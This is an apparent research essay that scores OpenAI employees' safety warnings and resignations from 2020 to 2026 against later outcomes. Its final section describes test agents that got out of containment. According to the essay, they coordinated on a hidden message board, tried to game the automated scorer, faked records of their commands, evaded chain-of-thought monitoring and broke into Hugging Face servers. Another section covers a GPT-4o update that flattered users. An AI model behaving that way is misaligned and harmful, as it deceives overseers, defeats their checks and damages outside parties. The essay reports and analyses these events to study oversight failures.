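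OpenAI's research leaders defended the dismissals in a 9 October note, which Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They agreed that the industry needed to preserve monitorability. OpenAI also told NPR, in a report that KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

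OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, and no court, regulator or independent inquiry appears to have settled the dispute since. The record should therefore list the reason for the dismissals as disputed. The reason Korbak was dismissed has no bearing on whether his warning about monitoring was correct. The record also needs a more precise date for that warning than "for months", which a dated internal message would provide.

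The dismissals may have a larger effect on future warnings. The letter says that the way OpenAI communicated the firings has made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI's staff will raise fewer objections or take more care to hide them, and future failures there will more often look like misses. This could happen even if OpenAI had excellent reasons for the firings, because colleagues who can't see the evidence have to guess what is safe to say.

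Openness also complicates comparisons between companies. thezvi credits OpenAI with doing a lot of good by letting staff post freely. A company that allows public criticism will have more warnings on record than an equally dangerous competitor that doesn't, so counting public warnings can make the more open company look worse.

### Quiet exits and people who stay

Some changes in safety leadership become public only by accident. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, head of its Preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning. Unnamed sources confirmed the move to CNBC, and OpenAI told the channel that he would still do core safety work. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in 2025 and became an intern on a team working on healthcare applications. Outsiders found out weeks later from his LinkedIn page. Obsolete notes that OpenAI announced neither change.

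Neither man is known to have objected to anything, so neither move counts as a warning. Neither left the company at the time, so a count of resignations would not show that the same job had lost its holder twice in under a year. Anyone studying whether lost expertise leads to failures needs a list of who held which safety post and when, and companies don't publish one.

Employees who object and keep their jobs are even harder to count. Wang estimated that the roughly 1,400 people who signed the July 2026 letter made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies, although she called this a guess. Few of them resigned. Most internal objectors sign nothing and leave only an email or a comment on a test report. These may be the most useful warnings, since the writer still has access to the system and can describe the problem without breaking a confidentiality agreement. The public usually sees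 them only if someone leaks them or an investigator asks for them.

### Searching for warnings after a disaster

Investigators and reporters rarely ask for internal messages raising safety objections until something has gone wrong. They then look for people who saw the problem coming, and in a large company they will often find some. Warnings about products that launched without trouble therefore usually stay private.

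Warnings can look far more predictive than they are when the public mostly learns of those that preceded failures. Imagine 200 product launches, 40 of which end in a safety failure. Somebody emails a manager to say that the product isn't safe before 20 of the 40 failures and 80 of the 160 successes. Warnings are equally common in both groups, so the true likelihood ratio is one and they carry no information about which launches will fail. Now suppose that reporters investigate every failure and find 15 of the 20 emails, while only 4 of the other 80 leak. The public knows of 19 warnings, 15 of which came true. Judged by the known emails, warnings came before 37.5% of failures and 2.5% of successes, giving a likelihood ratio of 15.

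The two emails that The New York Times reported after the Hugging Face attack reached the public in this way. They may still be evidence that certain people understood a specific weakness, which matters when deciding whether managers should have acted. But we can't tell from them how often OpenAI's staff send similar emails and no failure follows.

Outsiders can reduce the distortion by counting only warnings that were public before the outcome, such as Shane Jones's letter about DALL-E 3, although this leaves very few cases. A regulator or board with access to internal messages could do better by choosing launches at random, including uneventful ones, and searching the messages sent before each as thoroughly as reporters do after a disaster.

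## OpenAI's warnings and outcomes from 2020 to spring 2026

OpenAI has a longer public record of safety objections than any other AI company, but most of them are too general to score. Classifying the warnings requires two labels besides "hit" and "false alarm". A warning counts as "prevented" if the company dropped or fixed the product before release. It counts as "undecidable" if it was too vague to test, the facts are in dispute, or there is still time for it to come true.

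### The first exits and the board crisis

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in December 2020, and several colleagues joined him in founding Anthropic the next year. OpenAI said that the group planned to work less on products and more on research, and that it supported the move. Amodei has since said in interviews that he and his colleagues believed safety work had to accompany building ever larger models, and that it was more productive to pursue their own vision than to argue with someone else's. He denies the common story that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. None of them publicly objected to a particular OpenAI system at the time, so no one can tell whether their exit predicted later safety failures unless somebody produces a memo from 2020 that states their concerns.

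When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, so the directors couldn't tell how well those processes worked. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied that an outside law firm's review had found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. Both statements may be accurate, since directors can lose trust in a chief executive without believing that any product is dangerous.

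Toner was a director, not an employee, and she was describing past conduct, so her account doesn't count as a warning either. It is still relevant to how OpenAI treated criticism. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, recalls that before his dismissal Altman had berated her for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, says he wrote a memo in 2023 warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its most valuable technical secrets. He says a major security incident followed a few weeks later, and that he then sent the memo to members of the board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He says the "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers,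 and that OpenAI told him the memo was a reason he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI says his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputes many of his claims.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stolen details about its technology. That looks like the incident he meant, but OpenAI says it dealt with that breach before he joined. The memo may have been a correct warning if he meant a later theft, and it was a false alarm if there was no later theft, but the public wouldn't know about a theft by a competent spy. We can't judge the memo until somebody publishes it with a date and identifies the incident.

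### The resignations of spring 2024

Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 was the most senior public protest OpenAI had yet faced. He posted that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities before reaching a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wanted the company to spend more effort preparing for its next models, in areas including security, monitoring and robustness against attack. Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do.

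Leike's statement is undecidable because he named no system that would fail and no harm that would result. His list included security and monitoring, but that is not enough to connect it with the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack came 26 months after he wrote the list, and a list that long includes something relevant to almost any failure.

Leike's complaint about computing power was easier to check. In July 2023, OpenAI had promised his team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. When he left, Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never received anything close to the promised share. Altman's reply to Leike didn't mention computing power.

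OpenAI could have kept its promise by supplying most of the computing power near the end of the four years, in 2027. But it closed the team after ten months and has not published figures showing whether the researchers who took over the work received the rest of the promised computing power. If the sources are right, this counts as a broken commitment rather than a hit, though it gives some reason to trust Leike's judgment of the company.

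Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left a month earlier, gave a more dramatic warning. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI and was not ready for the consequences. He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought that AGI was still decades away and that people like Kokotajlo exaggerated its dangers. A warning that a company will mishandle AGI can't be tested until the company has built it.

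William Saunders, another former researcher, had resigned in February 2024. In September he told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, weak access controls would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Unlike Leike and Kokotajlo, he named a system, a weakness and a harm. However, he was describing the past, and no such theft is known. An auditor with OpenAI's old access records could check his claim about the controls, but outsiders can't. OpenAI's published defence of its safety record that summer was too general to settle the point.

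### The squeeze on GPT-4o's safety tests

OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could handle speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024, the same week that Leike resigned. Two months later, The Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressured to finish the safety tests in about a week to meet a launch date managers had already set. One unnamed employee complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Meyer, also citing unnamed sources, puts the testing time at nine days.

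OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the Post that the testers had completed the necessary work, but that the company was rethinking its approach because this had not been the best way to do it. So the two sides largely agree that the schedule was tight but disagree about whether that made the tests worse.

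The first evidence favoured OpenAI. In August 2024 it published GPT-4o's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. The card rated the model's ability to persuade people as a borderline "medium" risk and the other dangerous abilities OpenAI tracked as "low". OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model rated medium. If the hurried testers had missed a severe danger of the kind they were looking for, this fuller assessment should have revealed it, although OpenAI was again assessing its own model.

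Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, took his own life in April 2025, eleven months after OpenAI launched GPT-4o. His family sued the company and alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). They also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death, and says that he broke its terms of use and that the chatbot repeatedly told him to seek help. By March 2026, the company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a user's death.

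Raine died within twelve months of the objections, and his death involved the system that the objectors had named. To count as a hit, the shortage of testing time must also have mattered, and the evidence for that is weaker. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), even a year after the launch, most of the safety tests that could block a release checked for direct harm by malicious users. Staff did check how models answered questions about suicide, but research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. Another month of the same tests might therefore have missed the harms that can arise when a troubled teenager talks to a chatbot for half a year.

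The staff may also have been right that the tests were rushed, even if no harm came of it. Their objection can't be settled unless a court or an investigator establishes what a longer test would have found.

### Brundage, Adler and the teams that closed

By August 2024 OpenAI had lost nearly half of its AGI safety staff. Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 16 of roughly 30 people remained, and that the others had been "individually giving up" rather than coordinating their departures. The departures could also affect existing products because, as Goldman points out, researchers working on future AGI have devised some of the best methods for controlling today's models.

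Miles Brundage announced his resignation from OpenAI on 23 October 2024, after more than six years there. He led AGI Readiness, a team that advised OpenAI and the outside world on preparing for AGI, and Meyer reports that OpenAI was disbanding it. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier company, nor the rest of the world was ready for AGI. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He complained that the company had increasingly limited what he could publish, and said that AI companies in general cut corners on safety because their interests differ from society's.

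Brundage's dissent was mild. He showed Altman a draft of his statement, encouraged people to keep working at OpenAI, and said the company had offered to support his future research with money and computing power. OpenAI said it was excited to follow his work. Meyer suggests that Brundage may have left partly because more senior policy staff had arrived and taken over parts of his job. His warning was about a future that hasn't arrived, so it also can't be judged yet.

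Suchir Balaji, who had left OpenAI that August, also attracted attention in October. His main objection, that the company trained its models on copyrighted material, raises a serious legal issue but isn't a safety warning. OpenAI defends the training as fair use.

Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in November 2024 and gave his reasons in January 2025. He said that he was terrified by the pace of AI development, that the race to AGI was a very risky gamble, and that no laboratory had solved the problem of making such systems pursue human goals. His warnings were about the whole industry, and no incident at OpenAI in the following year could have proved them right or wrong. Altman and other executives have often acknowledged the risks of AGI while arguing that OpenAI should help to build it, so they and Adler disagreed more about what to do than about whether the danger existed.

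In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, which it had set up in September 2024 to promote the company's mission inside and outside the organisation. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", and the other members moved to different teams. OpenAI described this as routine reorganisation. It had closed two other teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in the previous 21 months.

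The number of teams OpenAI closed may overstate how much safety work it lost. Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, acknowledged that some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI also gave AGI Readiness's economic research to its new chief economist and spread the team's other staff across the company. Nobody has publicly traced a failure to a safety check that stopped because one of these teams closed.

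### The update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, and by the next day it had reached all of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users. It flattered them and, according to OpenAI's own review, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One person reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine (Infobae, *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores*, 2026).

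OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, came from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had seemed beneficial when tested separately.

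Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests on set questions and an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one. Both gave good results. Experienced employees also talked with the model for long periods, a procedure the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some said that the model felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported flattery, even though staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery.

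OpenAI then decided to release the update because it had passed the measurable tests, even though some testers had a bad feeling about it. In a review published a week later, the company called that decision "the wrong call".

The testers had noticed something that the A/B test was poorly suited to detect, because the test mostly measured whether users liked the new version, and people can like being flattered. Users' approval had helped create the problem during training, and it then helped get the update released. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the vibe checks.

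OpenAI's decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that models often seem odd and that it can be very hard to say exactly what is wrong with one. A manager had to weigh a few people's unease against perhaps hundreds of favourable measurements, and the company might never release a model if it held back every one that somebody found strange.

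The testers' objection narrowly counts as a hit. They identified the system, and the fault they noticed in its tone was at least part of the fault that appeared, but they named no harm. A stricter recorder could say that "the tone is off" is too far from "it will flatter people into bad decisions" to count as the same weakness. But OpenAI wrote that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other tests, even though it had every reason to play the objection down. The failure belongs in the middle of the severity scale because it affected a very large number of people but no lasting harm has been firmly established.

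This quiet objection is much better evidence than Leike's resignation, even though Leike had more authority and took a greater personal risk. The testers had used the specific model version they objected to, and OpenAI knew their opinion when it decided to release it. The result was clear within three days, and OpenAI confirmed both the objection and the failure. Leike's complaint was about the company's priorities in general, so outsiders have to judge whether it had anything to do with an event two years later.

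One correct warning isn't enough to judge how reliable the testers are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch, and it hasn't said how often testers felt uneasy about the others.

OpenAI promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to treat problems such as deception or an unreliable personality as possible reasons to block a release. In October 2026 the company again adjusted the free version of ChatGPT to make it less flattering, and Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that it designs ChatGPT to be agreeable and that this reinforces delusions and encourages dangerous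 behaviour. The allegations concern far more than the April 2025 update.

### Ryan Beiermeister and the "adult mode"

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would let adults have erotic conversations. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December. Adler, who had led product safety at the company, responded in The New York Times that OpenAI should first publish evidence that it had dealt with the mental health problems some users were experiencing.

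According to The Wall Street Journal, Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, told colleagues that adult mode could harm users, that OpenAI's safeguards against child-exploitation material were not good enough, and that the company couldn't reliably keep teenagers away from adult content. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, in the disputed case that Sayidali and colleagues describe. She called the discrimination allegation against her "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, and OpenAI denied that her objections played a part in her dismissal.

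Whatever the reason for her dismissal, her concern about teenagers is well supported. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of checking everyone's identity. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The article puts the number of underage users at 100 million a week, so that error rate could have let through around 12 million of them.

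Engineers had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content. When they used sexual material to reverse this training, the models also produced scenes involving incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. OpenAI's advisers on well-being unanimously opposed the feature, and one warned that ChatGPT could become a "sexy suicide coach".

OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Earlier that month, a spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* said the company wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, and that it still believed in treating adults like adults. When it shelved the feature, OpenAI instead said it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The Next Web reported that investors had also doubted that the profits would justify the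 damage to the company's reputation. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* connects the decision with OpenAI's wider move towards products for businesses, which also ended its video app, Sora.

In September 2026 adult mode still had no launch date, and ChatGPT continued to restrict requests for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). We therefore count the harm Beiermeister warned about as prevented. We don't know how much she contributed, since the advisers, the engineers' difficulties and the investors might have stopped the project without her. We also can't know how many people the feature would have harmed.

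### Zoë Hitzig and advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned the same day. She had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. In a New York Times essay, described in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she said that people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts because they believe it has no hidden motive. She worried that advertisers' money would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what they reveal, though she said she did not oppose advertising itself.

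Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules, but she feared later ones would not, because the ad business would give the company strong incentives to override its own rules. She compared this with Facebook's early promises about privacy. She also proposed alternatives, such as using profits from some customers to pay for others, or putting an independent trust in control of users' data.

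OpenAI argues that advertising pays for free access. Altman, who had once called ads a "last resort", made this argument that month in response to a Super Bowl commercial from Anthropic that mocked the idea. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see people's conversations, and that ads would not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. It also said it would expand as its safeguards improved.

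The financial incentive that worried Hitzig has grown. Advertising reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and by late October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform and ads were available in 89 countries. OpenAI has also changed the rules repeatedly. Southern, in Search Engine Journal, counted four updates in five months by August.

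Some of those policy changes loosened the rules, though they don't count as failures. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), as updated on 20 November, allows approved companies in the United States to advertise health insurance, medical tests, personal loans and legal services. It still bans ads from conversations about a user's sensitive health condition, grief, loneliness or serious money trouble. In February the ban covered health as a topic, so the November version appears narrower. A critic could see this as the gradual erosion that Hitzig described, while OpenAI can answer that it said from the start that it would expand.

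Nobody has shown that OpenAI has let advertisers influence answers or read private conversations. Some ads have appeared beside commercial questions about healthcare, but Southern cautions that this doesn't prove the ads broke the placement rules. At an advertising conference in October, OpenAI executive Samantha Jacobson said the company would protect users' trust even if that reduced revenue (Digiday, *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*).

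Hitzig set no deadline, so the default period of twelve months runs until 9 February 2027, and her warning cannot be decided yet. She made it easier to check later by saying which product she meant, what would go wrong with it and why. Her prediction can also be checked against OpenAI's published promises.

In March 2026, a senior executive left in protest at OpenAI's agreement with the U.S. Department of War, according to Tom's Guide. OpenAI said the agreement required lawful use and established safety protocols. The departure can't be scored without more detail about what the executive expected to go wrong.

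### The scores

The table contains one hit, one prevented harm and ten undecidable cases. Two of the undecidable cases, Aschenbrenner's memo and the complaints about GPT-4o's testing, are specific enough to match with a failure if someone establishes the facts. The hit rate would be three out of three if both were hits and one out of three if both were false alarms. The lack of confirmed false alarms is weak evidence of the critics' accuracy, because most of the warnings were too vague to be proved wrong.

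| Date of warning or exit | Who | What they said | What followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Anthropic's founders | No specific public objection at the time | They founded a competitor | Undecidable |
| 2023 | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Security too weak to stop foreign spies | He reports an incident soon afterwards; OpenAI disputes many of his claims | Undecidable |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's directors | Altman was not candid; Toner later said this included safety processes | Altman returned; a review found no product-safety motive | Undecidable |
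| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI is not ready for AGI | AGI's arrival remains in the future or in dispute | Undecidable |
| May 2024 | Staff testing GPT-4o | Too little time for safety tests | Lawsuits over users' deaths; OpenAI denies responsibility | Undecidable |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Products came before safety; his team lacked computing power | OpenAI closed the team; the computing promise was reportedly broken | Undecidable |
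| September 2024 | William Saunders | Engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | No known theft | Undecidable |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | No company is ready for AGI | OpenAI disbanded his team | Undecidable |
| January 2025 | Steven Adler | The race to AGI is a very risky gamble | Nothing that could settle it | Undecidable |
| April 2025 | Expert testers of GPT-4o | The update feels slightly off | It flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days | Hit |
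| By January 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister | Adult mode could harm users and reach teenagers | OpenAI shelved it in March 2026 | Prevented |
| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | Later versions of ads will break OpenAI's own rules | Looser rules, but no proven breach | Undecidable until February 2027 |

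## The emails before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed executives about how the company monitored new models during tests. No other known warning inside an AI company matches a later failure so closely. The attack also involved that monitoring, and OpenAI has since published a long account of what went wrong. Outsiders can therefore compare the employees' diagnosis with what happened, which is rarely possible, although nobody has published the emails themselves.

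### What the employees wrote

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that the two employees had written to top executives "months before" the attack. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing what they could do. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees say no further security measures followed.

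Reporters saw messages in which the employees expressed this worry. The article doesn't make clear whether the reporters also saw the executives' answer or heard about it from the employees. The claim that OpenAI added no protections relies on the accounts of the employees, who spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to discuss the matter.

The newspaper doesn't name the executives who replied. In the full story, which DT Next reprinted, employees say that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. That doesn't establish that Brockman or Stuckey received the emails.

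Two employees also told the newspaper that staff had raised concerns about testing for months, and that managers brushed them aside or acted too slowly. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security. As reported, his reply neither denies that the employees sent the emails nor explains what executives did about them. (The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, as it discloses in the story.)

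The Times presents the emails as part of a wider neglect of security, but some of its evidence concerns other weaknesses. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems that could have let it read employees' Slack messages. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The exchange may show how OpenAI's security managers reacted to unwelcome news, but the flaw was not in the test environment and has no known connection with the attack.

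### How the attack went unnoticed

In early July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated test environment to keep the agents off the internet. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

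Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack. According to the agents' written reasoning, the most common motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into accepting a false solution. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for the answers online.

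Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used customers' accounts on two other services. The attack belongs in the middle of the severity scale because it affected outsiders but caused no reported lasting harm.

Containment failed because the supposedly isolated agents all got their software from one internal service. They could leave messages for one another there, and flaws in the service gave them a way onto the internet.

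OpenAI staff had seen parts of this behaviour well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

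On 5 July, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it without the known weakness, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Early the next day, agents reached the internet again and soon exploited a different flaw. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand how much communication between agents mattered.

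Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and set off another alert. The investigation of that alert led OpenAI to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, nine days after it began, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

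OpenAI had been monitoring its models' "chain of thought", the text in which a model reasons about what to do next. But it had focused more on models that its staff used for coding than on models in training and testing. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concludes from the technical report that the company's monitoring was inadequate.

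Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, almost all from 7 July or later. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary, published the next day under the same title, that they did not assess the safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation, or check OpenAI's report. OpenAI later dismissed two employees who had worked on the investigation, for reasons that remain in dispute.

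OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own failings, so its admission that monitoring had a gap is fairly strong evidence. Its assurances about how well the new safeguards would have worked deserve more caution.

### Comparing the emails with the attack

| Point | The emails, as reported | What the investigations found | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI's newest models during testing | Mainly a research model that OpenAI never meant to release; GPT-5.6 Sol played a small part | Probable |
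| Weakness | Poor monitoring | Little monitoring of agents' reasoning in research tests; OpenAI took nine days to discover the attack | Yes |
| Response to alerts | Nothing reported | Staff saw signs in May, June and early July, but testing went on | Unknown |
| Containment | Nothing reported | Agents reached the internet through a shared service | Unknown |
| Cooperation between agents | Nothing reported | About 1,200 agents used the message board | Unknown |
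| Harm | Nothing reported | A break-in at another company | Unknown |
| Timing | "Months before" the attack | Agents misbehaved from May and attacked in July | Unclear |

The emails mention a system and a weakness that were both involved in the failure, so they count as a hit under the two-out-of-three rule. OpenAI accepts that its monitoring fell short and has not publicly disputed that the emails exist. The score is provisional because it depends on a newspaper's summary of a few sentences.

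It is uncertain whether the employees' emails were about the models that carried out the attack. Executives reportedly answered that OpenAI had to release the models on time, so the employees may have been worried about models that it was preparing to sell. An internal prototype carried out most of the attack, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The emails match the later failure well if they were about testing in general, but they described a smaller part of the problem if they were only about tests of particular products.

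According to the Times, employees also asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The agents escaped through vulnerable software, but OpenAI used it to supply them with code packages, which doesn't sound like managing safety. Until somebody identifies the software the employees meant, their questions can't count as a prediction of how the agents got out.

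The missing date also leaves the lead time unknown. If the employees wrote in March, they identified the weakness before agents are known to have used a message board or reached the internet without permission. If they wrote in June, they may have been partly reporting current misbehaviour that an OpenAI team had already seen in late May, though the email would still have given executives a good reason to act.

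A complaint about monitoring would also fit any failure that went undetected for a long time, whether agents attacked a company, leaked private data or deleted files. It gives no estimate of how likely the agents are to do any of these things. Axios reports that Anthropic's and Meta's models also hacked real systems during tests, so the same email from an employee at either company might have counted as a correct prediction too.

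The full emails could settle several of these points, and they may still become public. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August in an investigation into the attack, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents.

### Would better monitoring have stopped it?

OpenAI says that if its current chain-of-thought monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents began posting on the main message board on 8 July, about two and a half days before the first intrusion, and often wrote explicitly in their reasoning about what they were trying to do.

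The agents might have hidden their activity from a monitor, since they did a lot of research on how to alter the records of their actions. In more than 7% of the records the outside investigators examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. But these were small tests that a reader could easily spot. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the automated scorer. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it found affected the logs its monitors use.

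However, OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning exactly what the agents had done, so the improved system may detect that attack more reliably than the next one. No independent group has published a test of OpenAI's claim.

It's also unclear what the two employees wanted. OpenAI already had security tools that watched for unusual network activity, and one of those tools raised the 27 June alert. More such tools might have made little difference, but automated review of the agents' reasoning would probably have helped much more. People couldn't have done that review unaided, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. To analyse a small fraction of their records, Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI processing and relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

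Detecting the behaviour would not have been enough. In June OpenAI's responders knew that agents in a cybersecurity test had built a message board and were using it to move through the network, and they let the test continue. In July they discovered a more serious compromise, fixed the flaw that had allowed it, and restarted the tests within two days. Even on 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours after the alert to begin shutting the tests down. During that time agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

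OpenAI now requires its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The alert of 27 June might have ended differently under that rule. But executives who had told employees that tests must move as quickly as possible would have had to accept frequent interruptions. There is no evidence that the on-call staff who kept the test going in June were under the same pressure, or that they had heard of the emails.

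The employees' case is strongest for the months before July. When OpenAI reviewed old records, it found that cheating had increased during the training of the main model behind the attack, and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had increased sharply. In some cases training had rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions, which made them more likely to do it again. If staff had been reading those records in the spring, they could have corrected the training before the model reached ExploitGym. However, the Times mentions only testing, so the employees may not have asked for anyone to read the training records.

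Even good monitoring would not have removed other causes, such as impossible tasks and a shared service with unknown flaws. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had bypassed new safeguards and reached the internet.

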